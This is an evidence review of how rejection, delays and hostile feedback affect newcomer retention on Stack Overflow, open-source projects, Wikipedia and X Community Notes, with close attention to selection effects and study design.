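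But accepting an answer requires returning to the site. A person who posts a question, solves the problem alone and never returns counts as dissatisfied, and also never answers anyone else's question. Miura partly addressed this by using other users' votes, instead of the asker's choice, to sort the answers. The pattern remained but was weaker, as one would expect if some of the original difference came from askers who had already left.

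Deletions also affect the comparison. Stack Overflow automatically deletes unanswered questions with a negative score after 30 days, and after a year it also deletes those with a score of zero and few views or comments. The data are therefore missing many unanswered questions that interested nobody, which may make askers who got no answer look more capable than they were. Miura repeated the analysis on questions less than a year old whose scores had not fallen below zero, which these rules would not have removed, and found a larger benefit from a satisfying answer.

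Miura's results are compatible with the Raspberry Pi tally, because asking again and helping others are different outcomes. A programmer who gets a good answer has a reason to ask again, but may still lack the time or knowledge to answer other people's questions. The number of returning askers may therefore overstate how much a project short of volunteers gains from treating them well. Miura also found that people who got an answer participated more in the site afterward, whether or not they accepted it.

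### Newcomers who answer questions

Newcomers who post an answer have already volunteered to help, so losing them may harm the site more than losing those who ask questions. About half never post a second answer. Bornfeld and Rafaeli studied about a million people who posted their first answer on Stack Overflow or four other large sites in the same network between January 2013 and March 2016. Among people whose first Stack Overflow answer received no comments, those with an accepted answer were 29% more likely to answer again than those with a score of zero. Those with a positive score were 14% more likely, and those with a negative score were 25% less likely. These are relative changes, so if 50% of people with a score of zero answered again, about 37% of those with a negative score would.

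The Raspberry Pi tally shows the same order for answerers: 30.5% posted again after an upvoted first answer, 20.5% after one with no votes and 14.9% after a downvoted one. Downvotes are therefore linked to leaving more consistently for answerers than for askers. This makes sense because an asker mainly wants a solution, while an answerer may mainly want to know that someone found the answer useful.

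The figures for negative scores are based on incomplete data. About 70% of Stack Overflow answers with a negative score had been deleted by the time of the study, and the site removes the author's identity from deleted posts, so the people with the worst-received answers are mostly missing. If they left the site more often than those still in the data, Bornfeld and Rafaeli underestimated the association between a negative score and leaving.

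There is also some reason to doubt that votes themselves make newcomers stay. From mid-2010 to the end of 2012, users gave newcomers' answers unusually many upvotes, peaking during a company campaign called the Summer of Love. For part of that time, newcomers with a positive score were less likely to answer again than those with a score of zero. Bornfeld and Rafaeli left these years out of their main analysis. If upvotes reliably encouraged people, their effect should not have reversed when they became more common. One explanation is that votes usually go to capable, committed people who would have stayed anyway, and that this was no longer the case when users upvoted more generously.

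Among people who have already posted several times, the evidence that harshness matters is weaker. In *From Asking to Answering*, Bachschi, Hannák and colleagues (2020) studied 1.2 million people with at least five posts, nearly a third of whom had never answered a question. They measured each subject area's negativity as the percentage of votes that were downvotes. Among the largest areas, this ranged from 5% for Microsoft's .NET to 19% for the language PHP. A figure 10 percentage points higher was associated with 3.6% lower odds of ever posting an answer. In the smaller group whose gender and location the researchers could infer, the association was indistinguishable from zero.

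The paper's introduction says that people in more negative areas also take longer to post their first answer, but its regression shows the opposite. Among people who answered at all, those in more negative areas did so after about 9% fewer questions. The study included only people who had posted at least five times, so it leaves out anyone who gave up after a bad first response.

Gender was far more strongly associated than negativity with whether people ever posted an answer. People whom Bachschi and colleagues classified as women from their names had 52% lower odds of doing so than comparable men. This fits the company's statement that women felt less welcome, but the study did not measure how others had treated them.

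### Comments and their tone

Newcomers who receive comments are generally more likely to stay, even though comments are what Stack Overflow's critics complain about most. Bornfeld and Rafaeli found that newcomers with a comment on their first answer were 7% to 20% more likely to answer again, depending on the answer's score. The increase was largest for answers with a negative score. Earlier studies of question-and-answer sites and forums had disagreed about whether comments encourage people, discourage them or make no difference.

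The researchers recorded only whether an answer had a comment, though, and 31% of comments came from the answerers themselves, who were already showing an interest in the site by coming back to discuss their answers. Another 44% came from the askers, and these may be thanks or requests for more detail.

Ericson found no detectable effect of tone, but his measure was crude. He used a general list of positive and negative words in which "kill" and "die" score −3, even though "kill the process" can be helpful programming advice. He thought that getting a comment at all probably mattered more than its wording. He also pointed out that other people read the comments, and that some people who never post had told the company that discouraging comments were one reason. These people would not be included in a study of those who have already asked a question.

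Mahbub, Manjur and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Factors Influencing User Contribution and Predicting Involvement of Users*, concluded that people who post less get more negative feedback. They compared people who had asked one question, two to five, or more than five, 375,199 people in all. The ratio of downvotes to upvotes supports the conclusion, falling from 0.79 for one-time askers to 0.71 and then 0.47. The mean number of downvotes per person rises across the three groups, from 0.5 to 1.3 to 4.2, because people who ask more questions collect more votes in total.

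The figures on tone are less convincing. The share of people with moderately negative comments was almost the same for one-time askers (20.1%) as for those with two to five questions (20.7%), and was clearly lower only in the most active group (13.6%). Even that drop may come from the method, because Mahbub and colleagues gave each person one score for the tone of all the comments they had received. Comments are positive on average, so a person with thirty comments will usually have a positive score, while a person with two may easily have a negative one by chance. The most active group would therefore have fewer negative scores even if all groups received the same mix of comments.

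The study also counts feedback on every question a person asked. People who stay have time to learn what regulars expect, so better feedback may be a result of staying. The researchers' program for predicting who stays was right 89% of the time, but it has the same problem, because a person with 16 answers has almost certainly asked more than one question.

Pudipeddi and colleagues made a fairer prediction of who would leave, using only what had happened up to a given post. They trained their model on equal numbers of people who left and people who stayed, so guessing would be right half the time. After a person's first post, the model was right 72.6% of the time. Using only the time between opening an account and posting, which ended before anyone had responded to the newcomer, it was right 69.7% of the time. Adding the number and speed of answers, comments, scores and all the other information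 improved accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points.

Much of what separates leavers from stayers is therefore present before the community does anything, so a simple comparison of well-treated and badly treated newcomers could easily pick up a selection effect. The 2.9 pp is not a limit on the harm a bad response can do, because some of the later information overlaps with the earlier information and the model did not include closure.

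### The fall in questions

Stack Overflow users posted fewer than 1,000 questions in September 2026, compared with about 109,000 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). PPC Land's yearly totals, which are steadier than monthly ones, fell by 39% in the six years before chatbots became widely available, from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, and by 92% in the next three years, to 109,000 in 2025. These counts leave out deleted questions. Older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real fall is probably steeper.

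Unfriendliness could have contributed to the first part of the fall in questions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* argues that people asked less once it became hard to write a question that would stay open. The timing fits loosely, since criticism of the site's moderation grew from 2018. But Spolsky was already worried about hostility in 2012, and the site kept growing. Yearly questions passed one million in 2011 and two million in 2013. A growing archive of answers would also reduce new questions without driving anyone away, because more programmers would find an existing answer by searching.

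Chatbots are more likely to be the main cause of the second part of the decline. Neha Sharma and Simin Li found that the drop after ChatGPT's release was concentrated in the most common questions, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*. Seven months after the release, questions that combined topics in new ways made up 40.9% of posts, their highest share since 2020. We would expect this pattern if programmers had switched to chatbots, because a chatbot trained on the site's archive should do best on problems the archive already covers. Slashdot reported that 64% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey said they visited the site less often for simple questions.

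Chatbots do not account for every change on the site after 2022 either. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg notes that moderators went on strike in 2023 and that the site changed its policy on AI-written content, both of which could have reduced activity. In *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, Amir (2026) reports that AI pushed expert contributors off the site. With fewer experts, more of the remaining questions may go unanswered.

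The two explanations also overlap. A chatbot answers in seconds and never closes a question as a duplicate, so a beginner who switches may want to get answers faster, to avoid being told off, or both. Years of harsh responses could have made people more willing to leave once they had an alternative. The monthly totals cannot separate these motives or show whether the missing questions would have come from newcomers or long-time users.

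## Rejected and harshly reviewed code in open-source projects

Someone can write a Stack Overflow question in half an hour, but a first pull request may take days, much of which can go into learning how the project works. Ehsan Akhgari, later a Firefox developer, needed a month just to turn the browser's source code into a working program. So a newcomer has often lost more time when a project rejects or ignores their code than when Stack Overflow users close their question. But people who get as far as submitting code may be more determined to begin with.

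### From submission to merge

Mozilla, the organization behind Firefox, publishes its review process, and its engineers have argued about it in public. Mozilla calls a proposed change a patch and tracks most of its work in Bugzilla, where each problem has its own page.

Mozilla's *How To Contribute Code To Firefox* recommends problems labeled "good-first-bug" to newcomers and tells them to submit a patch without asking for permission. Many used to ask, and Mike Hoye, who worked on Mozilla's volunteer community, found about forty people who had asked in a comment whether they could work on a problem, got no answer and left. Hoye (2014) told colleagues in *Contributor pathways, engagement points and bug mentoring* that almost all of them were from places such as India and southeast Asia. Engineers were looking only at pages where somebody had set a flag requesting their input, and newcomers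 didn't know they had to set it. Hoye did not report how many people stayed after getting an answer, so the forty cases don't show how many newcomers Mozilla lost because nobody replied.

Some engineers disputed that these people were a loss. One said engineers ignored such comments because they rarely led to a useful contribution, and another described newcomers who needed every change dictated to them. Akhgari replied that starting work without asking is rude in some cultures, and credited the decision to stay to the people who had helped during that first month.

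The newcomer then needs a reviewer. Hoye (2013) reports in *Following up* that contributors often requested a review without naming a reviewer, so the request went to nobody in particular. At a later meeting, Mozilla staff estimated that about 8,000 patches had never been reviewed.

Most first reviews come back marked "Requested Changes", even for experienced contributors, and Mozilla warns that this does not mean the work is bad. A newcomer who has not read the warning may well mistake the label for a rejection. Each revision also means another wait. Glek's *review stop-energy (was 24hour review)* (2013) began a debate in which the engineer Boris Zbarsky complained that contributors often overlook some of a reviewer's comments, which forces the reviewer to check everything again. But he excused newcomers from the stricter rules because submitting a first patch "is scary enough as it is".

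A maintainer may merge a change, decline it or never decide. Many rejections have little to do with the quality of the code. *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions* (Legay, Decan and Mens, 2018) reports that Gousios and colleagues traced most rejections to people working separately on the same code. For example, two people may fix the same fault, and the maintainer can merge only one fix. Contributors usually check whether somebody has already done the work, but they don't announce that they are about to do it. Contributors also told Gousios and colleagues that rejection is hard to accept because it could damage their reputation as developers.

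### How often people return after a rejection

Legay and colleagues collected every pull request up to October 2018 from three large projects: Ansible, which automates server management; Rails, a toolkit for building websites; and Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. They checked whether each contributor later submitted another.

| Project | First pull requests accepted | Acceptances followed by another pull request | Rejections followed by another pull request |
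|---|---|---|---|
| Ansible | 54.2% | 85.6% | 73.0% |
| Rails | 61.3% | 83.9% | 69.2% |
| Kubernetes | 49.1% | 95.5% | 88.2% |

The difference looks larger when rejected and accepted pull requests are compared by how often they were a contributor's last. In Ansible, this was true of 27.0% of rejected pull requests and 14.4% of accepted ones. Rejected pull requests were also nearly twice as likely as accepted ones to be a contributor's last in Rails, and more than twice as likely in Kubernetes.

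Only the first column describes newcomers. The other two cover all pull requests, so someone who submitted 200 counts 200 times. This is why the return rates are so high, even though half of all open-source contributors contribute only once. Kubernetes has the highest rates because it had about 23 pull requests per contributor, compared with about 7 for Ansible and about 6 for Rails.

Counting pull requests instead of people could also create the whole gap. Suppose 90 people each submit one pull request and never intend to submit another, and maintainers accept half of them. Ten regulars submit 100 each, and maintainers accept 80% of those. Only 10 of the 100 people return, and rejection has no effect on who does. Another pull request would still follow about 94% of acceptances and 81% of rejections, because regulars wrote a larger share of the accepted pull requests than of the rejected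 ones. That gap is about as large as Ansible's.

Legay and colleagues also used a Cox regression, which estimates how soon an event happens, to compare contributors with the same number of earlier pull requests and the same time since their first. In Ansible, contributors whose earlier work maintainers had always accepted were 1.7 times as likely to submit again at any given moment as those whose work they had always rejected. The figures were 1.6 for Rails and 2.1 for Kubernetes. This comparison deals with much of the problem in the example, but it does not account for skill or for whether an employer pays the contributor to work on the project. Either could raise both the acceptance rate and the chance of returning.

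The delay before the next pull request differed even more. Ansible contributors who had more than two-thirds of their pull requests accepted had a 72.2% chance of submitting another within ten days, compared with 31.5% for those who had less than one-third accepted. Part of this difference may be because people paid to work on the project submit often and know what maintainers want.

Newcomers face more rejection than regulars. In Ansible, maintainers accepted 54.2% of first pull requests, but 80.0% of the first fifty from people who had submitted at least fifty. Some of the increase is presumably learning, and some arises because people who kept getting rejected stopped before reaching fifty. Kovalenko and Bacchelli (2018), in *Code review for newcomers*, compared reviews of newcomers' code with reviews of other people's. The only difference they found that held in the vast majority of projects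 was that maintainers merged a smaller share of newcomers' changes.

### Replies to a first pull request

*Does the First-Response Matter for Future Contributions?* (Assavakamhaenghan, Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues, 2021) looked only at newcomers. It covered the 20 projects with the most contributors on npm, a large collection of JavaScript packages. Of 43,398 pull requests, 12,003 were the contributor's first to the project, and 71.1% of these received a comment. Maintainers can merge a change without commenting, so the other 28.9% were not all ignored. Some of the comments may have come from bots, because the researchers left removing bot comments to a later, larger study.

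A program for rating the tone of software discussions scored the first comments between −3 and 4, on a scale from −5 to 5, and most were neutral. The scores are only a rough guide to how a newcomer would feel. Phrases typical of the lowest-scoring comments included "wrong branch" and "odd whitespace changes", which are ordinary corrections. In the researchers' own example of a discouraging reply, the commenter calmly says that the proposed behavior "seems undesired" and that they would rather keep the current one. The commenter doesn't insult the newcomer, but does tell them that the project does not want the work.

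The 2021 publication was a plan with a pilot study, so it did not test whether replies affected retention. The full study, published in *Empirical Software Engineering* in 2023, covered about 2.8 million first pull requests. Only about 640,000 of them, less than a quarter, had a first response. This share was far lower than in the pilot, presumably because the pilot covered only very active projects. Most of the responses were positive. About half of the negative ones were constructive, and over a third simply criticized. Newcomers who had exchanged comments with the project were more likely to contribute again, but characteristics of the project, the person and the change also mattered a great deal. As with comments on Stack Overflow, the exchange may reflect commitment rather than cause it.

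### Review delay and the 48-hour claim

Maintainers are often advised to review code quickly. Open Source Guides' *Setting your project up for success* cites a Mozilla study in which contributors who got a code review within 48 hours returned at "a much higher rate". The guide gives no figures.

The source appears to be a set of slides called "Measuring Engagement", which presented the results of Mozilla's *Contribute/analysis* (2014), a short project to explore the organization's existing data on contributors. One of the project's questions was whether response times affect the chance that someone contributes again. Mozilla staff could volunteer to answer it in *Question 2*, a ticket by a user called adam. Nobody did, and the ticket is still open, with two comments about where to find the data and no result.

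Versions of the claim with different time limits also circulated inside Mozilla. One staff member told colleagues that research showed a reply within a day or so had a huge effect on retention. According to notes on a talk at a meeting in Portland, David Eaves, who advised Mozilla on its community, gave a limit of 24 hours and warned that newcomers who waited as long as a week were unlikely to return. None of these versions included the number of newcomers, their return rates or a definition of returning, so nobody can check how large the difference was or whether chance could explain it.

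Even a large difference in return rates between contributors who got fast reviews and those who got slow ones could come from which patches reviewers chose to handle first. The engineer Taras Glek observed in 2013 that reviews were fastest when the reviewer and the author worked on the same project, slower across the organization and slowest for "random community member[s]". People close to a team have reasons to stay besides fast reviews. Reviewers may also deal quickly with small, clean patches, whose authors are more likely to be experienced.

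In the debate Glek started, engineers argued mostly from experience. One asked whether anyone had recent statistics on review times. Another, a volunteer, did most reviews at weekends and could not promise a reply within a day. A third thought regular contributors did not need reviews within 24 hours, since they had other work to do, but that the limit might be feasible for newcomers. Hoye admitted the same year that Mozilla had little insight into why new contributors stopped responding.

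Mozilla nevertheless adopted fast replies as policy. Mozilla's *Code Review* asks active contributors to answer a review request within one working day, even if only with a date or a polite refusal, and states that "Silence is not an option". Mozilla's *Getting reviews* now says that most reviews happen within a business day or two. The policy makes sense without the 48-hour claim, since replying "I'll look at this on Friday" takes a reviewer almost no effort.

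Other evidence on delay is at most suggestive. Legay and colleagues found that the longer a pull request had been open, the less likely maintainers were to accept it. Rejection became more likely than acceptance after 28 days in Ansible, 25 in Kubernetes and 5 in Rails. The researchers thought contributors might treat a long wait as a rejection, but did not test whether people who waited longer were less likely to return.

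In *Results of Community Research*, a developer of Bugzilla, an open-source project, counted its contributors in every 30-day period since the project began. Whenever the project stopped taking most changes before a release, the number of contributors fell dramatically and then recovered slowly. The fall is unsurprising, because the count included only people whose patches had been merged. But the slow recovery suggests that people didn't simply wait for the freeze to end, since that should have produced a burst of held-up patches.

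In *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023) surveyed 75 developers, about half of them from open source, and found that they considered a quick reaction extremely important. Castelluccio and Rastogi (2026), who studied review speed at Firefox, write that long delays can discourage contributors, but they cite earlier work for this and did not measure it.

### Who becomes a long-term contributor

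*Why Do Newcomers Abandon Open Source Software Projects?* (2013), one of the few studies to test directly whether silence drives newcomers away, found no evidence that it does. Steinmacher and colleagues examined five years of messages from newcomers to Hadoop Common, part of a system for processing large amounts of data. Fewer than one in five newcomers stayed. Who answered them and what kind of answer they got did seem to influence whether they left. The study covered only one project and could have missed a small effect, but it is more direct evidence about silence than the 48-hour claim.

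*What Make Long Term Contributors* (Zhou and Mockus, 2012) uses records from the issue trackers of Mozilla and the Linux desktop project GNOME, where people report and discuss faults. Newcomers' odds of becoming long-term contributors were more than twice as high if the project fixed at least one fault they had reported. The odds were also more than twice as high for people who started by commenting on someone else's report instead of filing their own. The first result could mean that success encourages people, or that capable people write reports that are easier to act on. The second is harder to attribute to the project's response, since it concerns what newcomers did before anyone answered them.

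Legay and colleagues report that Zhou and Mockus also found newcomers who received a very fast response were less likely to stay, which complicates the advice to reply quickly. Zhou and Mockus treated very fast responses as a sign that newcomers were getting little attention, because such responses were often negative. A maintainer can close a report in two minutes without reading it properly, and a project that measures its reviewers only by the time to first reply could encourage this.

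Later work on barriers to newcomers is often cited for more than it can show. Steinmacher and colleagues (2015) gathered accounts from newcomers and experienced developers and listed the obstacles they described, including late replies and impolite comments. Such accounts can show only that newcomers meet these obstacles. *Welcoming Newcomers* summarizes the study as finding that most newcomers who leave do so because nobody responds, the response is unwelcoming or confusing, or the next step is unclear, but researchers would need to count departures to know what causes most of them.

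Newcomers' early behavior also predicts how long they stay. Ouf and Guizani grouped contributors by their activity in their first 12 weeks. Those whose early burst of activity faded stayed for a median of 8 months, compared with 13 to 14 months for those who remained active, either weekly or intermittently. Part of this difference is to be expected, because people whose activity has faded by week 12 are already closer to leaving. The study did not examine how reviewers had treated each group, so it is unclear whether bad reviews contributed to the fading.

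### Hostile reviews

Reviewers can reject code politely or accept it rudely, so return rates after rejection are weak evidence of how hostility affects retention. Most researchers who study hostile reviews ask developers about their experiences or search for toxic comments, which include insults, profanity, threats and similar language.

Egelman and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review*, surveyed 1,317 developers at Google about what they called pushback, in which a reviewer blocks a change and the author feels there is unnecessary personal conflict. Pushback was fairly rare but had lasting consequences. They then tried to detect it from records such as the number of review rounds and the time spent on them. These measures caught most cases of pushback but also flagged many harmless reviews, because difficult code can need many rounds even when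 everyone is friendly. Pushback at Google also varies with the author's gender, age, and race or ethnicity. The developers were all employees, who can't leave a project as easily as volunteers can.

Milder kinds of destructive criticism are more common. *Destructive Criticism in Software Code Review Impacts Inclusion* (Gunawardena et al., 2022) surveyed 93 software practitioners. More than half had received negative feedback in the past year that was too vague to act on, and nearly a quarter had received inconsiderate negative feedback. Participants also imagined getting either constructive or destructive criticism of their code. Women considered the destructive version less appropriate than men did and were less motivated to keep working with the reviewer. These answers describe intentions after an imaginary review, and someone who avoids one reviewer may still stay in the project.

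GitHub's 2017 Open Source Survey, which drew about 5,500 responses on GitHub, provides the most direct figures on contributors leaving. Eighteen percent of respondents had personally experienced a negative interaction in open source, and half had seen one between other people. Most of these incidents were rudeness. Of those who had experienced or witnessed bad behavior, 21% said they had stopped contributing to a project because of it, or at least a tenth of all respondents.

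If people reported their reasons accurately, hostility drives away a noticeable number of contributors, including some who only witnessed it. However, the survey did not ask how new they were to the project when they left. The true share could be higher, because people who had given up on open source altogether were less likely to answer the survey. It could also be lower, because someone who left for several reasons may remember the insult best.

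Outsiders are often hostile to maintainers, too. Miller and colleagues (2022), in *"Did You Miss My Comment or What?"*, read 100 toxic discussions on GitHub. In many of them, users demanded free work from maintainers, though project members also wrote toxic comments, often in technical disagreements. Such demands may wear down maintainers, who now also have to sort through AI-generated pull requests, and tired maintainers may be curter with the next newcomer.

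Recent studies have examined where toxicity occurs more than how it affects retention. *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025) used a program to classify comments in 2,828 GitHub projects. Toxicity was more common in popular projects and far more common in gaming projects, but less common in projects with a corporate sponsor. It was also associated with delayed pull requests, complex changes and repeated rounds of review. Newcomers who meet hostility have therefore often had a long wait too, so a study that measured only one of these could attribute the effects of both to it. The researchers advise newcomers to begin with a company-backed project that suits their skills and to avoid gaming projects and stale ones.

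Toxicity also increased with the time people had spent on a project, which does not suggest that newcomers are its main targets. It may still affect some groups of newcomers more than others. In open source, gender minorities and people with disabilities more often report stalking, sexual harassment and similar abuse, and bad treatment is more strongly linked to feeling unwelcome in these groups.

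*Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (2025) compared 202 toxic conversations with 696 others to find out where discussions turn hostile. Bitterness, impatience and frequent use of "you" were among the warning signs. The researchers hope moderators can retain contributors by stepping in early, but did not track which participants stayed.

### The Linux kernel mailing list

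The best-known case of harsh review is the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Developers email their changes to mailing lists, where anyone can read the replies. The project's founder, Linus Torvalds, was notorious for abusive messages. Sarah Sharp, who maintained the kernel's USB 3.0 driver, objected publicly in 2013 and announced in 2015 that she had stopped working on the kernel because of how its developers treated each other.

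Not every exchange on the list was abusive. In *The "Shut the f\*\*k up" Phenomenon* (2021), Ferreira and colleagues read 1,545 emails about changes that kernel maintainers had rejected. Two-thirds of the emails that went beyond technical matters contained something uncivil, most often frustration, name-calling or impatience. That share does not apply to all replies, because it excludes purely technical ones and covers only rejected changes, where tempers are likely to be worst.

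Torvalds directed his most famous outbursts at experienced maintainers, who he thought should have known better, and Sharp was not a newcomer either. Newcomers may have been harmed mostly by reading the mailing list. Someone who sees Torvalds insult a maintainer with ten years' experience may decide never to send a first patch. Studies of retention miss such people, as they do on Stack Overflow.

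In September 2018 Torvalds apologized for his personal attacks and took about a month off. The project replaced its "Code of Conflict", which mainly told contributors to expect criticism, with a code of conduct that rules out insults and personal attacks. In late 2024 the committee that enforces the new code restricted a file-system developer's participation in one release after an abusive email. Torvalds can still be harsh, and in August 2025 he called a late set of changes "garbage" in a reply to another experienced maintainer.

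Comparing how many newcomers stayed before and after September 2018 would not clearly show the effect of tone. Companies pay most of the people who write kernel code, and a paid developer may put up with abuse that would drive a volunteer away. The number who return also depends on which companies are hiring and what hardware they need Linux to support. A better study would compare unpaid newcomers across the kernel's subsystems, each with its own maintainers, to see whether more of them stayed where reviewers had changed their tone the most.

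## Whether rejection causes newcomers to leave

Newcomers whose work is rejected usually return less often than other newcomers, but this gap can appear even if rejection doesn't cause anyone to leave.

Suppose 1,000 people each make a first contribution. Half are committed, and reviewers reject 10% of their contributions. The other half are casual visitors who take less care, so reviewers reject 40% of theirs. Among the committed newcomers, 30% will return whether or not their contribution is rejected, compared with 5% of the casual visitors.

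| | Committed | Casual | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 50, of whom 15 return | 200, of whom 10 return | 250, of whom 25 return (10%) |
| Accepted | 450, of whom 135 return | 300, of whom 15 return | 750, of whom 150 return (20%) |

Accepted newcomers return twice as often as rejected ones, but the whole gap is a selection effect. The same 175 people would have come back if reviewers had accepted every contribution.

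### What controls can and cannot repair

A researcher who knew which newcomers were committed could compare accepted and rejected newcomers within each half and would find no gap in either. In practice, researchers have to guess who is committed from what they can see, such as the quality of the first contribution. Suppose their guess is right for 80% of the people in each half. Among newcomers they label committed, 26.4% of the accepted and 17.5% of the rejected return. Among those they label casual, the figures are 11.8% and 6.5%. The average gap is still about 7 pp, compared with 10 before the adjustment, so a fairly good control removes less than a third of a gap that is entirely spurious. The Wikipedia regressions with hand-coded good-faith newcomers have this weakness, because a newcomer can act in good faith without intending to stay.

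Statistical controls work better when researchers know a lot about people's past behavior. Zhou and colleagues compared Wikipedia newcomers who were similar on 164 characteristics, including their earlier edits and the text of their question to a mentor. They cite a test on Facebook data in which this kind of adjustment matched the results of an experiment only when it included detailed records of past behavior. Someone making a first edit has almost no such record. Zhou and colleagues also benefited from Wikipedia assigning mentors at random, which means that how often a mentor answers questions is unrelated to who the newcomer is. An editor who reverts a newcomer, however, has usually read the edit first, so the decision can depend on the newcomer's work.

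The 2012 regressions could overestimate the effect of a revert, but they could also underestimate it, because they compared newcomers who had made the same number of edits in their first session. A newcomer who gives up right after a quick revert makes fewer edits in that session because of the revert. Controlling for the number of edits would then remove part of the revert's effect from the estimate.

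Natural experiments avoid some of these problems by using a rule change or cutoff that treats similar people differently, so researchers depend less on guessing who was committed.

### Holding edits back until someone approves them

Some Wikipedias use software called FlaggedRevs, which holds each newcomer's edit in a queue and shows readers the last approved version until a trusted volunteer approves the edit. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) covers 17 language editions that had switched it on. It compares newcomers who first edited in the 90 days before the switch with those who first edited in the 90 days after, nearly 2 million in all. A newcomer counted as returning if they began another editing session within 60 days.

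The return rate fell very slightly, with a coefficient of −0.044 (p = 0.031) that would lower a rate of 67% to about 66%. The result was significant at the usual threshold but not at the stricter one that Tran and colleagues also applied because they were running several tests. In the same model, the odds of returning were about 3.6 times as high for registered newcomers whose first edits became public as for those whose edits did not. The two groups' edits differed in quality, so this much larger gap could easily include a selection effect.

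The study does not show that rejection is harmless, because reviewers reverted about the same share of newcomers' edits under FlaggedRevs as before, though often before readers could see them. The change in the return rate therefore measures the effect of making everyone wait for review, including people whose edits reviewers later accept. FlaggedRevs also didn't notify newcomers when reviewers approved or rejected their edits, so some may never have found out.

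When Tran and colleagues wrote, the median wait for edits by people without accounts was two hours on German Wikipedia and more than 13 days on Russian Wikipedia. An average across such different editions could hide losses where the wait was long. The before-and-after comparison could also reflect other changes, although a single outside cause is less likely because the editions switched at different times.

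The monthly number of edits by people without accounts fell by about 0.6 standard deviations after the switch, while first-time editors with accounts were as active as before. Wikis that block people without accounts altogether may lose more. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021), Hill and Shaw compared activity on wikis just before and just after they began requiring an account. Tran and colleagues summarize the result as a drop in contributions from both newcomers and established participants.

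### Barring newcomers from creating articles

From September 14, 2017 to March 14, 2018, English Wikipedia tested a stricter rule for creating articles. People could create one only if their account was at least four days old and had made ten edits. Anyone else who tried saw a page that suggested easier tasks, a practice page or writing a draft for review.

Supporters saw the trial partly as a way to spare newcomers from having their first articles deleted. In *ACTRIAL wrap-up*, an article in The Signpost, Kudpung (2018) recalled arguing for helping genuine newcomers "rather than slamming a CSD door in their faces". CSD, the criteria for speedy deletion, let administrators delete a page without discussion.

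Before the trial, the Wikimedia Foundation's research plan, *Autoconfirmed article creation trial*, predicted that a smaller share of new accounts would make any edits. The volunteers' planning page on Wikipedia, also titled *Autoconfirmed article creation trial*, noted that 25% of new accounts started by creating a page, so the number making a first edit might fall by as much as a quarter.

Neither drop appeared. In the trial's first two months, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Autoconfirmed article creation trial/Post-trial Research Report* found no change in the share of new accounts that edited or in their average number of edits. The share of newcomers who survived, meaning they edited in both their first and fifth weeks, was 3.3%, up from 2.8% in similar periods of 2014 to 2016. The analyst could not tell whether the trial had caused the increase.

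Among newcomers who created drafts, survival fell from 5.2% to 4.6%. But during the trial this group also included people who would otherwise have created an article directly. The analyst found no significant change when comparing them with a similar mix of people from earlier years. This is surprising because the analyst also found that only about 1.2% of pages created as drafts ever became articles.

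The trial may have had two opposite effects. Some newcomers avoided having an article deleted, which might have kept them on the site, while others gave up when they found they could not create one. If the two effects canceled out, overall survival would stay the same even though deletion drives people away.

The trial could also have missed a moderate effect. If the new rule affected a quarter of new accounts and made them a fifth less likely to survive, overall survival would fall from 2.8% by only about 0.14 pp, much less than the unexplained rise of 0.5 pp. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large loss of newcomers but weak evidence against a smaller one. In April 2018, Wikipedia's volunteers voted 207 to 26 to make the rule permanent.

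### When a score decides

Ideally, researchers would compare newcomers whose contributions were equally good but were accepted or rejected by chance. A regression discontinuity design can come close to this by comparing people just above and below a cutoff on a score. For example, a program might treat contributions scoring 0.401 differently from those scoring 0.399. The newcomers who made them should be almost identical, even in ways that nobody recorded. If their return rates differ sharply, the difference in treatment probably caused it.

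TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, used it on 23 Wikipedias where software estimates the probability that an edit is damaging. Edits that score above certain cutoffs get a colored flag in the list that volunteers check. The flags greatly increased reverts:

| Flag | Chance of a revert just below the cutoff | Chance of a revert just above it |
|---|---|---|
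| "Maybe damaging" | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| "Likely damaging" | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| "Very likely damaging" | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% |

At the first cutoff, about 11 in every 100 edits were reverted only because the software had flagged them. Flagging raised the chance of a revert more for registered editors without a profile page, many of whom are new (from 5.6% to 18.1%), than for editors with one (from 4% to 7.4%).

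These extra reverts are close to ideal for studying retention, but TeBlunthuis and colleagues did not check whether the editors came back. A follow-up would be feasible. If a revert lowers the chance of returning by 8 pp, as the hand-coded regressions suggest, newcomers just above the first cutoff should return about 1 pp less often than those just below it. Detecting that difference would take very roughly 26,000 newcomers on each side of the cutoff if about a fifth of them normally return. The data contained about 4 million edits near that cutoff by registered editors without a profile page, although many would be by the same people or would not be an editor's first edit.

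The closest test of how accepting or refusing a first contribution affects a volunteer comes from X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers there write Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to the public if its helpfulness score is above 0.4, which requires good ratings from people who usually disagree. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) compared people whose first note scored just above 0.4 with people whose first note scored just below it. Its latest version includes notes up to June 2026.

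They estimated that publication raised the chance of writing a second note by 9.6 percentage points, from about 69.2%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.3 to +23.5 points (p = 0.14), so the true effect could be zero or very large. A simpler model gave 3.25 points, which was also not significant. That figure measures the effect of crossing the cutoff. X had earlier shown some notes whose final scores fell below the cutoff, so the effect of publication is probably larger.

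As a check, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues looked for jumps at three other scores, where nothing happens to a note. They found changes of −2.0, −1.9 and +3.2 pp, compared with +5.0 pp at the real cutoff. None of the four was significant, but the largest was at the real cutoff, which is weak support for a real effect.

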